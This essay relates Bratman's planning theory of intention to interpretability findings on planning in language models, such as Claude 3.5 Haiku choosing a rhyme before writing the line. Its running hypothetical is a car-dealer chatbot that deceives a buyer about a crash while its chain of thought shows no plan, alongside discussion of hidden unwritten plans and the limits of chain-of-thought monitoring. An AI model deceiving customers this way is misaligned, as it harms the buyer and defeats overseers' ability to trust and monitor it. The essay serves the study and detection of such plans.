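# Bratman's planning theory of intention and plan-like states inside neural networks

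## What happens inside a language model when it writes

The planning theory of intention, which the American philosopher Michael Bratman has developed since the 1980s, is an account of what it is to intend something. On this account, an intention is a plan state, a commitment to act that shapes later reasoning and conduct. We recognise it by what it does, whether or not it feels like anything. Bratman wrote about people, but interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have recently found states in language models and game-playing networks that represent a later word, move or decision and help bring it about. How closely these states resemble plan states is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one, and it matters most when the plan would be to deceive.

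A buyer asks a used-car dealer's chatbot whether a car has ever been in a crash. The dealer's records, which are in the model's input, list one. The model replies that the car has had a quiet life with one careful owner, and nothing it wrote, in the reply or before it, mentions misleading the buyer. Suppose the model had nevertheless settled on misleading the buyer before the first word of the reply. Since the model wrote no sentence expressing this intention, the intention would have to be some pattern in the numbers the network computes that existed before the reply and caused it. Whether such a pattern is possible depends on how a language model produces text.

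### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends that list up through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes information within each position, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain in their study of a model from the AI company Anthropic. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in this form (leaving out some rescaling):

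stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

Because the total is a sum, researchers can examine what any single component added to it, and a much higher layer may still be able to use something that a low layer added.

The network's final layer gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The software around the network then samples a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes. Only the sampling step is random. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes generation as a process in which the current internal state and the sampled token fully determine the next state. Two runs on the same prompt therefore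 diverge only when they sample different tokens, apart from rounding errors.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this chain of thought token by token, like any other text, and it becomes input for everything they write after it. In the case described, no plan to mislead the car buyer appears there, though it is the obvious place to look for one.

### What one pass leaves behind for the next

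When a user types "The capital of Texas", a language model processes the four words together in its first pass. At each attention layer, every position produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key works roughly as a label and the value as the contents. The software stores both in the KV cache so that the network doesn't have to process the whole prompt again at every step, as *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains. The first pass ends with "is" as the likely next token, and the software samples it. In the second pass, the only new input is "is". At each attention layer, the new position forms a query, compares it with the stored keys, and takes in the stored values in proportion to how well their keys match. If the match with "Texas" is strong, the new position takes in much of what the network computed there, and the model outputs "Austin".

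Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this sentence to point out that a model may already have a representation of Austin at the position of "Texas", before it has written "is". A reader could not tell this from the word "is". The cache links the early state to the later word, and every later pass can read the same stored values, whether it comes five tokens later or five hundred.

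Later tokens do not change the entries already stored in the cache, because attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. A later pass therefore cannot correct an early state and can only give it less weight or add conflicting information at its own position. The same network could recompute the whole cache from the same tokens, so the cache is not a private memory separate from the text. The software stores it to avoid repeating the computation.

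The phrase "hidden plan" can mean a plan that begins and ends within a single forward pass, or an unwritten plan that a model carries across several passes. Lindsey and colleagues found an example of the first kind when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A representation of Texas formed partway through the model's layers and helped to produce "Austin" in the same pass. In the second kind, a state from an early position guides words that come much later. The one-word lie "no" could fit in one pass, but the chatbot's reply about the careful owner takes many, and each has to fit the same false story.

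Even then, the forward passes might not share one stored plan. Each might compute the same aim again from the same prompt, and the text would look the same. To tell which is happening, an experimenter has to change the early state and see whether the later words change with it.

A plan can last across many passes without having taken long reasoning to make. Each layer draws only on the outputs of the layer below it, at its own position and at earlier ones, so unwritten information can travel forwards through the text but only upwards through the layers. The number of layers therefore limits the length of a chain of unwritten steps, however many passes the model makes. Information can return to the bottom layer only by being written as a sampled token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the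 length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable step in between.

The limit depends on the model's design. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound at 21,235 steps for one of Google's Gemma 4 models. For DiffusionGemma, a related model that works over a whole stretch of text in repeated rounds, the bound is 608,016 if what passes between the rounds is unreadable, and 23,571 if people can read it. These are upper bounds on computation, so we can infer little from them about how much reasoning the models actually do. For ordinary language models, though, they make an elaborate secret plan much less plausible than a simple one, because an elaborate plan would probably have to be put into words at some stage, while a simple aim could stay in the cache for a whole conversation.

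### Tools for looking inside

Researchers interpret a model's activations, which are numbers, by looking for features, which are directions or components in the activations that each stand for one concept. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLP parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, made of 30 million features, and labelled features by looking at the texts in which they were active. One group of features responded to Texas. The substitute only approximates the real model, and the researchers report that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A diagram of features is therefore a hypothesis about the model until someone tests it on the model itself.

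A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence's main verb is in the past or present tense. Training and using the probe do not change the network.

The remaining tools intervene in the model's computation. Ablation removes a feature or component to show what depended on it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the open model Qwen-3 14B continues with "an accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that features for the upcoming noun were active before the model wrote the article. When they set such features to zero, the correct "an" became less likely.

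Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations to test whether its behaviour shifts as predicted. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B a line of verse ending in "wing", which the model followed with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". They then took the average difference in activations between lines with that rhyme and lines rhyming with "light", and added it at one token near the end of the first line. The second line became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Because they changed the activations at only one token and the model produced the rhyme several passes later, the cache must have carried the change. This is very direct evidence that an early state can govern a later word.

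In activation patching, the experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another. The effect is the normal run's score minus the patched run's score, where the score might measure how strongly the model favours the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and switched on the California features they had found with a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

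These interventions can all mislead. If ablating a state changes nothing, the model may still have used it, because a second copy elsewhere can take over. Steering can instead make a state seem to matter when it normally does not. Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may push several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a route the model does not normally take. An experiment that both removes a state and supplies it, with the predicted result each time, is much stronger evidence than either half alone.

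### Information that is there but does no work

A model's activations contain far more information than you could tell from its next word. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists grammatical structure, facts about the world and the truth of statements among the things that researchers have recovered with probes. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the networks' activations with about 80 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and did about as well as on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations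 that the networks started with. With random ones instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 per cent. The networks were older and simpler than today's language models, but in any network, recovering information with a probe does not show that the network uses it.

A probe can also predict a model's future words because the text is predictable, even if the model hasn't planned them. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but nobody would say that the model had planned anything.

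A network may compute information that later passes use without having learned to compute it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish pre-caching, where a network computes something now that is useful only later, from breadcrumbs, where what helps with the present word also happens to help with later ones. Ordinary training allows for both, since an error at a late position also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues compared normally trained networks with "short-sighted" ones, trained without that adjustment. On an artificial task that rewarded preparing a number for later use, the normal network reached an error of 0.016 and the short-sighted one 0.97, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. So networks can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. On ordinary text, small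 models performed only slightly worse with short-sighted training, which suggests breadcrumbs, though the gap grew with model size.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 2, where the features that best predicted words up to five tokens ahead were mostly ones already useful for the present word. Both results are averages over ordinary text, most of which requires no plan. How far ahead a model plans seems to depend a good deal on the task. In models trained on artificial problems, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before an output carried information mainly about the next few tokens in grammar problems, but about much later tokens in path-finding problems. Writing a rhyme, or a lie that has to stay consistent, may be more like path-finding.

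### Planning forwards and backwards

Forward planning means having an internal state that represents a later word and causes the model to produce it. Backward planning means using that state to choose the earlier words so that they lead up to the later one. In the bookkeeping example, the model plans forward if its "accountant" state causes it to write "accountant", and backward if that state also makes it write "an" instead of "a". The Texas sentence shows how a model could plan forward without planning backward. A state for Austin at the position of "Texas" may well cause the later "Austin", but the model would have written "is" next whatever the capital was, so it didn't choose "is" to lead up to "Austin".

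Backward planning requires more than forward planning and is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a plan, because it involves doing one thing for the sake of another. The used-car chatbot would be planning forward if, before replying, it had a state that represented the false claim about the car's history and caused it to make that claim. It would also be planning backward if the same state led it to open by mentioning the careful owner, to make the claim about the crash easier to accept.

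## What an intention is on Bratman's theory

People apply the idea of intention both to actions, as when a man breaks a vase intentionally, and to states of mind, as when a woman intends to visit Boston next month. Philosophers have usually started with the action. Suppose a woman raises her arm to signal for a taxi. She wants a taxi and believes that raising her arm will get her one. On one view, raising her arm with this intention is just raising it because of that desire and belief, so there is no separate state of intending. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, calls this a "glue theory" of intention.

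Bratman starts with intentions about future action. In an example from *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston starts looking for an airline ticket and no longer considers a ticket to Paris. The intention makes this difference before there is any trip for a desire and a belief to explain, and would do so even if the traveller died before going. Bratman (1987) set out the theory at length in the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. It explains what an intention is by describing what it does between the moment a person forms it and the moment they act, and the standards of rationality that go with this role.

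Bratman gives two reasons why people decide in advance instead of making each choice when it arises. First, deliberation takes time, and deciding early lets people act on careful thought even when they have little time to deliberate. Second, people need to coordinate. For example, a traveler's sister can meet the plane only if she knows when it lands. The first reason depends on limited resources. A system that could think everything through again at every step with little effort would have less use for intentions, and a language model does run its whole network again for every token.

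### Settling a question and keeping it settled

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, sees nothing irrational in wanting to play basketball today and also wanting to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational, because an intention controls what a person does, while a desire only influences it. The intention has this control if it lasts until the time for action, and the person sees that the time has come and nothing interferes. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, lists control among three basic features of intention in Bratman's 1987 book, along with stability and a role in further reasoning. Control includes correction along the way. In *Moore on Intention and Volition*, Bratman observes that a person who has planned to take a taxi at six and misses the first one will try to get another.

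Settling a question means choosing one option among several so that the question is closed for the time being. Bratman points out that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive. A traveller choosing between two equally cheap and fast trains has no more reason to take one than the other. Once she has picked the earlier one, she sets her alarm for it and tells her sister when to come to the station, even though she still likes both trains equally.

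Stability is the tendency of an intention to persist unless there is reason to reconsider it. Bratman makes this resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention, and distinguishes kinds of new information by how they affect it. If the traveller learns that no trains are running, she can no longer rationally intend to take one and has to reconsider. If she learns that the train has a good restaurant car, she has another reason to take it and no reason to reconsider. Cases in between are harder. For example, a man who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert arrives to find that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them. The price counts somewhat against the theatre, but it doesn't stop him from going.

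The American philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report", a judgement of what is desirable given what the person now believes. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, there is in general no reason to act on it. Bratman thinks intentions are more stable than this. Suppose a man intends to go to the theatre but would switch to a concert if he thought it over. Reconsidering takes time, and he may have arranged other things around the theatre, such as a late supper nearby. If the concert is only slightly better and the gain doesn't justify reconsidering, he can reasonably go to the theatre anyway, even though he would have decided against it on reflection. According to Bratman, this result is at the heart of the idea that intentions involve commitment.

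It also suggests a way to tell a stable intention from a choice that someone keeps making afresh. A person who decides again every minute will choose the same thing as long as the reasons stay the same, and so will look like someone with a stable intention. To tell them apart, one has to change the reasons after the original decision, enough that a fresh decision would go the other way, and see whether the person keeps to the original choice. The used-car chatbot presents the same difficulty, because it might compute the same aim again from the same prompt on each forward pass.

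People seldom deliberate about whether to deliberate. They rely on habits of noticing some problems and passing over others, and Bratman considers it reasonable to keep an intention when the habits that lead a person to keep it serve that person well enough in the long run. Makowski thinks this account favors keeping plans too much. In unstable surroundings, people often abandon an intention without reconsidering it, and Makowski proposes that plans should also meet a norm of "plasticity", which takes the demands of the planner's environment into account.

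A puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka tests how stable an intention should be. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make them sick but not kill them. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reason left to drink. Edward McClennen argues that a "resolute" chooser would drink anyway, since a person with a policy of sticking to such plans would win the money. Bratman disagrees. He thinks people should abandon a plan when it is obvious to them that doing so would be better and they have no special reason to distrust their own judgement.

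Bratman is more lenient about machines than about people. The designer of an artificial planner can choose whichever habits of reconsideration work best overall, and these might make the planner more stubborn than a reflective person could justify being. An artificial system that kept to a plan longer than was sensible could therefore still have a plan in the relevant sense.

### Plans that leave things open

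Bratman's running example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention belongs to a plan that is still partial, because it doesn't yet include a way of getting from the hotel to the airport. Bratman has to find one by means-end reasoning, which is working out the steps needed to carry out what one already intends. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine before weighing any options. The theory calls this step filtering, which means ruling out options that are incompatible with what one already intends. He then chooses between a taxi and a bus, both after the meeting, using ordinary preferences about speed, convenience and cost.

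Two norms of rationality underlie this sequence, and one is consistency. Bratman calls a person's intentions weakly consistent if they could all fit into one plan that is possible to carry out, and strongly consistent if that plan could be carried out while the person's beliefs are true. Rational intentions should normally be strongly consistent. Meeting a friend and taking a limousine conflict only because of what the traveller believes about the times.

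The other norm is means-end coherence. A plan should always contain at least as much detail about means as the person believes it needs by that time. On Friday it may be fine not to have planned how to reach the airport, but by late Sunday afternoon it would not be. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) adds stability over time as a separate norm.

Bratman says that people's plans are usually only as detailed as their skills require, so a skilled basketball player who intends to take a jump shot need not intend to stop on his left foot, even though he knows the shot will involve doing so. We should therefore not expect a planner, human or artificial, to have a separate intention for every small step.

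It is less clear why anyone ought to obey these norms. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has suggested that coherence for its own sake would amount to "psychic tidiness". Bratman answered in 2017 partly by appealing to the usefulness of planning and partly by arguing that the norms track conditions planning agents must meet to govern their own lives, both at a time and over time. Experimenters can leave this dispute aside to some extent, because the norm of consistency is accompanied by a regularity they can test for. Bratman writes that when people notice that their intentions conflict, they generally try to revise them. Experimenters can look for such revision in a network without first deciding whether a network can be irrational.

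### Why Bratman does not reduce intentions to beliefs and desires

The example of the two trains suggests why a desire is not enough for an intention. Choosing a train does not change the traveller's desires or her beliefs about the trains, apart from what follows from the choice itself, yet she now reasons and acts differently. Bratman sees no reason to treat what has changed in her as a desire.

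On Bratman's theory, an intention also differs from a belief about what one will do. In his example, someone plans to stop at a bookshop on the way home but tends to be absent-minded, especially once on the bicycle and on "automatic pilot". On reflection, they don't believe that they will stop or that they won't, but they still intend to. The philosopher J. David Velleman argues that an intention is a special kind of belief about oneself. Bratman objects that this view has trouble separating what people intend from what they merely foresee, since a person can be equally sure of both.

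Bratman doesn't claim that every creature with goals has intentions in this sense. A cat may act on its beliefs and desires alone, without settling on partial plans in advance. Other philosophers still argue that human intentions, too, consist of beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, considers this question unimportant for designing artificial agents, because a state with a special role deserves separate treatment whatever it is made of. The question is also unimportant when researchers search a network for plan states, because they need to know what a state does, and it could do this whether or not it breaks down into simpler states.

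Some states bring about an action without being intentions, and this may be the theory's most important point for experiments on networks. Bratman makes it in reply to the legal philosopher Michael Moore. When a person opens a window, events in her nervous system may represent each movement of her arm, start it and correct it as it goes. Moore held that such events are intentions. Bratman calls them executive representations and denies that they are intentions. Someone who is confident that her arm is paralysed can still try to raise it. She may then have an executive representation of the movement while believing that she will not make it, but it would be irrational for her to intend the movement while believing this. Executive representations also need not play any part in a person's planning.

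The state behind a language model's forward planning might be only an executive representation. It would still causally affect the later word, but whether it was an intention would depend on what else it did before the model produced that word.

Trying to do something also differs from intending to do it. Bratman imagines a man playing two video games, one with each hand, and steering a missile towards a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Each is hard to hit, so he tries for both, and through skill he hits the first. He hits it intentionally. But if he had intended to hit the first target, he would equally have intended to hit the second, and he would have had two intentions that he knew he could not both fulfil. Since his strategy was rational, he must have intended something weaker, perhaps to hit one target or the other. A network can likewise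 contain states that favour several incompatible words at once. It will produce one of them, and may do so without having settled on that word beforehand.

### The two bombers

The theory's most famous example, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces from Bratman's 1987 book, concerns two pilots who want to weaken an enemy country. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children in it and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a great deal, but has concluded that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs the harm. Bratman holds, as he thinks common sense does, that Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means, while Strategic Bomber only expects them as a side effect.

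Both pilots foresee that children will die, and both go ahead. Neither needs to want the deaths for their own sake. They differ in how the deaths figure in the rest of their thinking and conduct, and three of the roles of intention show this difference.

Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when lessons start and which part of the building is full. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to destroy the plant, but not how to kill the children. If his bombs destroyed the plant and left the school standing, his plan would still have succeeded.

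The intention also filters Terror Bomber's other options. Suppose headquarters suggests dropping leaflets to warn the town of a raid. Terror Bomber has to rule this out because it would empty the school. Strategic Bomber can consider it on its merits, and would presumably welcome it if it didn't endanger the attack on the plant.

Finally, Terror Bomber tries to bring about the deaths and adjusts his actions to succeed. If he learns on the morning of the raid that the children have moved to a church hall, he changes his target, while Strategic Bomber still flies to the plant. Bratman regards this kind of adjustment as characteristic of intending. Someone who intends to hit a target will normally change how they mean to hit it when they learn more about where it is.

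*Contrastive Intentions* uses the same three roles to argue that a man named Ben does not intend a family's death. Ben is under no pressure to find a means that would guarantee it, he doesn't have to avoid actions inconsistent with it, and he doesn't endeavour to bring it about. In a milder case, which Bratman takes from Gilbert Harman, a driver squeezes into a tight parking space knowing that this will scratch the next car, but he doesn't intend to scratch it. Bratman remarks that if the driver somehow missed the car, he would not come back with sandpaper to scratch it.

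By these tests, a complete lack of interest in a result is good evidence that someone doesn't intend it, but keeping track of the result doesn't prove that she does. A marathon runner who expects to wear down her sneakers normally pays no attention to how worn they are, and Bratman takes this as a sign that she doesn't intend to wear them down. But he notes that a runner might track the wear for another purpose, such as measuring how far she has run, without intending it.

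Philosophers have mostly used the two pilots to discuss the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the story leaves too much of the pilots' psychology open. If both pilots have the same beliefs about what causes what, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill the children, and this unwarranted choice might by itself explain the moral difference. Di Nucci's objection is to the moral doctrine, whereas Bratman was mainly interested in the psychology. Still, the objection shows how much depends on facts about the pilots that their actions on a single day would not reveal.

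### A technician who hides a failed job

A deceptive plan is a plan state whose aim or chosen means is to get someone to believe something false. The three tests apply to such plans much as they do to the bombers. Marta, a freelance technician, has agreed to move a dental practice's patient records to a new computer system. The transfer goes wrong overnight, and several hundred records disappear. She writes to the practice manager: "The new system is live. Invoice attached." Both statements are true, but Marta knows the manager will conclude that the records are safe.

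A second technician, Owen, has had the same accident and sends the same message. He also knows that it will give the manager a false belief. But he sends it because the staff need to know which system to use that morning, and he wants to find out how many records he can recover before he explains what happened. The manager's false belief is a means for Marta, who will not be paid if the truth comes out, but a side effect for Owen.

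Their messages are identical, so the difference has to show in what else they do. Marta looks for ways to make the manager believe that the job succeeded. She takes a screenshot of a page on which every record happens to be complete, and she moves the error log to a folder that nobody opens. Owen doesn't need to do this, because nothing he is trying to do requires the manager to be wrong.

Marta also drops options that would reveal the truth. The company that makes the software could probably restore some of the records, but it would copy the manager in, so she doesn't ask for help. When the manager suggests going through the new system together, Marta finds a reason to put it off. Owen writes to the company at once. He might be embarrassed if the manager read the correspondence, but that is a drawback for him to weigh against the benefits, whereas Marta's plan rules out the option before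 she has weighed anything.

Then the manager begins to have doubts and reports that a patient, Mrs Hale, is missing from the system. Marta retypes the record from the paper file and replies that it was under a misspelt name. When the next patient turns out to be missing, she will need another explanation and will look for one that fits the first. Owen tells the manager what happened.

On the morning of the message, both technicians believed that the manager was about to be misled, so we could not tell from that belief which of them had a deceptive plan. Likewise, if a probe recovered the same information from a language model's activations, we still would not know whether the model had a deceptive plan.

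Owen is not blameless. Bratman thinks our use of the word "intentionally" partly reflects our concern with responsibility, so people can do something intentionally, and be responsible for it, without having intended it. We might well say that Owen intentionally left the manager with a false impression.

A person can also lie with hardly any plan. A third technician, caught off guard by a phone call, might blurt out that everything went fine and regret it a second later. Bratman is unsure whether spontaneous actions like this come from intentions. His example is catching a ball thrown without warning. The catch is voluntary, but so automatic that tracing it to an intention seems strained, given how closely intentions are tied to planning. The technician's lie is perhaps less automatic than the catch, but if he does nothing further to keep the manager from finding out, most of what made Marta's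 conduct a plan is missing.

### What the theory says about consciousness

None of the roles of intention is defined in terms of phenomenal awareness, which is felt experience as distinct from information being available for reasoning and report. We can tell that Marta has a deceptive plan from how she would act in various circumstances, without asking what it is like for her to hide a failed job.

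The roles require information to be available for reasoning. If the aim of keeping the manager uninformed had no influence on whom Marta asked for help, it would not be filtering her options. Whether she must also know that she has this aim is disputed.

Bratman makes several passing remarks about consciousness, including one about the marathon runner. Suppose her sneakers are a family heirloom, and she consciously notes, as she runs, that she is wearing them down. Bratman says we would probably now describe her as wearing them down intentionally, but she still need not intend to. So a person can knowingly cause a result, and be conscious of it, without intending it.

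On Bratman's account, two people who share an intention to travel to Boston each have intentions with quite complicated contents, which refer to each other's intentions and to how their plans fit together. He expects the objection that this is too much for limited minds, and replies that much of what they intend may be tacit, outside what they consciously have in mind. Consciously, each may think only that they are doing this together. The rest can lie in their dispositions, for instance to keep track of what the other person is trying to do and to be annoyed at themselves after failing to support it.

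Felt experience comes up once, in a passage Bratman quotes from Moore. Moore argues that decisions create a new mental state, because after deciding we no longer "experience the conflict the same way". Bratman agrees that decisions settle matters, but he focuses on how the resulting intention shapes later planning and action, and leaves the experience aside.

Bratman's theory does not commit him to the view that a being without experience could have intentions. He often says that he is describing agents like us, and human planners are conscious. Someone could accept every role he lists and still insist that only a conscious being has real beliefs and desires, and hence real intentions. The planning theory contains no premise that supports this claim, so it would need a separate argument. The theory does allow us to ask whether a system has a state that fills the roles separately from whether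 that system is conscious.

### A program designed to fill the roles

Bratman has also helped to apply the theory to machines. With David Israel and Martha Pollack, who worked on artificial intelligence at SRI International, he designed an artificial agent that would reason with plans. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), their paper on the design, starts from the fact that agents, whether humans or robots, need time to think and that the world can change while they think. Plans in their design mainly serve to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. The design later became known as IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture.

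The agent has separate stores for its beliefs, its desires and its intentions, which are organised into plans. A fourth store, the plan library, contains recipes, which are beliefs about which actions would achieve which results. The designers reserve the word "plan" for what the agent has adopted. Similarly, a language model that has learned from its training text how people deceive each other has recipes for deception, but having them is not evidence that it has adopted a plan to deceive.

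Reasoning begins with a component called the means-end reasoner. It takes a partial plan, such as reading a certain book today, and proposes ways to complete it, such as borrowing the book from the library or buying it. A second component, the opportunity analyser, proposes options when the agent's surroundings change. These options go to the compatibility filter, which compares them with the agent's existing plans. Those that pass go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs them against each other and forms new intentions. The new intentions join the existing plans and help to filter later options.

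Whether the filter blocks a plan depends on how much of the plan the agent has filled in. An agent that plans to spend all its cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book in the afternoon, because it could pay by card, but it can't also intend to pay for the book in cash.

The filter saves effort only if it works faster than deliberation, so it may have to be crude. For example, it might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that a crude filter will sometimes be "leaky", letting through incompatible options, and sometimes "clogged", blocking compatible ones.

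A strict filter would also make the agent ignore emergencies and unexpected opportunities. The design therefore includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent deliberates about an incompatible option anyway and reconsiders its earlier intention. The designers illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie intends to fix a dead video display by replacing its picture tube, and has brought a new tube with her. What she does next depends on what she finds and on how sensitive her override is.

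| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | What she does | Was this the right policy here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | Turns up the contrast | Yes, she saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | Repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
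| There is a spare tube on site, worse than hers | No | Fits her own tube | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | No | Fits her own tube | No, a brief comparison would have paid |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | No | Fits her own tube | Yes |

No setting of the override gets all six cases right. Rosie misses fewer improvements if she reconsiders more readily, but she also wastes more time. In the last case, which parallels that of the man who walks into the theatre, she does something she would have rejected if she had thought about it, and the designers don't consider this a fault in her.

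The 1988 paper doesn't specify which conditions should trigger the override. Cariani points out that an override that always predicted the result of deliberation correctly would make deliberation unnecessary, so a useful one has to be fallible and require little effort. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in one respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Other researchers expressed the theory in formal logic. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque specified the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals, and used them to analyse three roles that Bratman gives to intentions.

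In the 1988 design, a programmer who wanted to know what the agent intended could look in the store of intentions. The design has no component for producing experience, and the designers do not suggest that it needs one. Nobody built such a store of intentions into language models. Training may have produced something that serves the same functions, perhaps spread over many parts of the network, or it may have produced something that serves only some of them. Researchers have to find out by experiment.

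### The roles as tests

The later sections compare experimental findings with the six roles below. They use "planning" in Bratman's sense, whereas some AI researchers use the word to mean simulating the results of possible actions before choosing one. A state can fill one role without being an intention. For example, an executive representation fills one when it brings about a movement, but it is not an intention. The case for calling something a plan state therefore gets stronger as it fills more of the roles.

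1. Settling. Before it acts, the system has chosen one option among several that were open to it, and the question is closed for the time being.
2. Control of conduct. When the time comes, the state brings about the intended action. If experimenters remove the state or replace it with another, the action changes accordingly.
3. Stability. The choice persists when new information arrives, including some information that would have led the system to choose differently if it had decided afresh.
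4. Means-end reasoning. The state leads the system to find and take steps towards what it intends, filling in a partial plan as it goes.
5. Filtering. Because of the state, the system leaves out options that are incompatible with what it intends, even when they would otherwise be attractive.
6. Tracking. If circumstances change or a first attempt fails, the system adjusts its steps so as to reach the same result.

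## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end in the right sound. A language model could improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could have an ending ready first and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues investigated which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does. According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

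Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". "Rabbit" fits the carrot and rhymes with "grab it". If the model were improvising, it would combine meaning and rhyme only at the last word. The researchers found that much of the relevant computation took place at the line break, before the model had written "His". The line break is a token, so it has its own activations and cache entries.

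### How the researchers found the features

The researchers considered individual neurons hard to interpret, because a single neuron often performs several unrelated functions. They therefore worked with their substitute for the MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one:

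features at layer ℓ = threshold(E(ℓ) × stream at layer ℓ)

imitated MLP output at layer ℓ = D(1→ℓ) × features at layer 1 + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) × features at layer ℓ

E and D are tables of numbers that training adjusts, and the threshold sets a feature to zero if its input is too weak. Training reduces the sum of two terms, the squared difference between the imitated and real MLP outputs and a penalty for active features. Because of the penalty, only about a hundred features are active at a typical token, few enough for people to examine. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the features should represent.

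They then draw an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. One feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. To make these contributions add up, the researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt. The graph can therefore show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why attention moved it.

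### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

In the graph for the carrot couplet, features active at the word "it" activate features for rhyming with that sound. At the line break, these activate features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". Other features favour words containing the "ab" of "grab". When the model reaches the end of its line, the features for possible endings feed into others that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

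The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and switched on a feature for "green" found in a separate poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also tried the "green" intervention at every other token, but it affected the last word only at the line break.

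The researchers suppress the feature with negative steering, which is harsher than ablation because it pushes against the feature instead of setting it to zero. It is therefore not very surprising that "rabbit" becomes less likely. The line the model writes instead is more informative, since an intervention that simply damaged the computation would be unlikely to produce a good line with another suitable rhyme.

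The same features also affected words in the middle of the line. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote a group of features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit". They also had the model rewrite the whole second line, drawing 500 samples per experiment, and found that it planned backward, changing the line's structure to fit the new ending.

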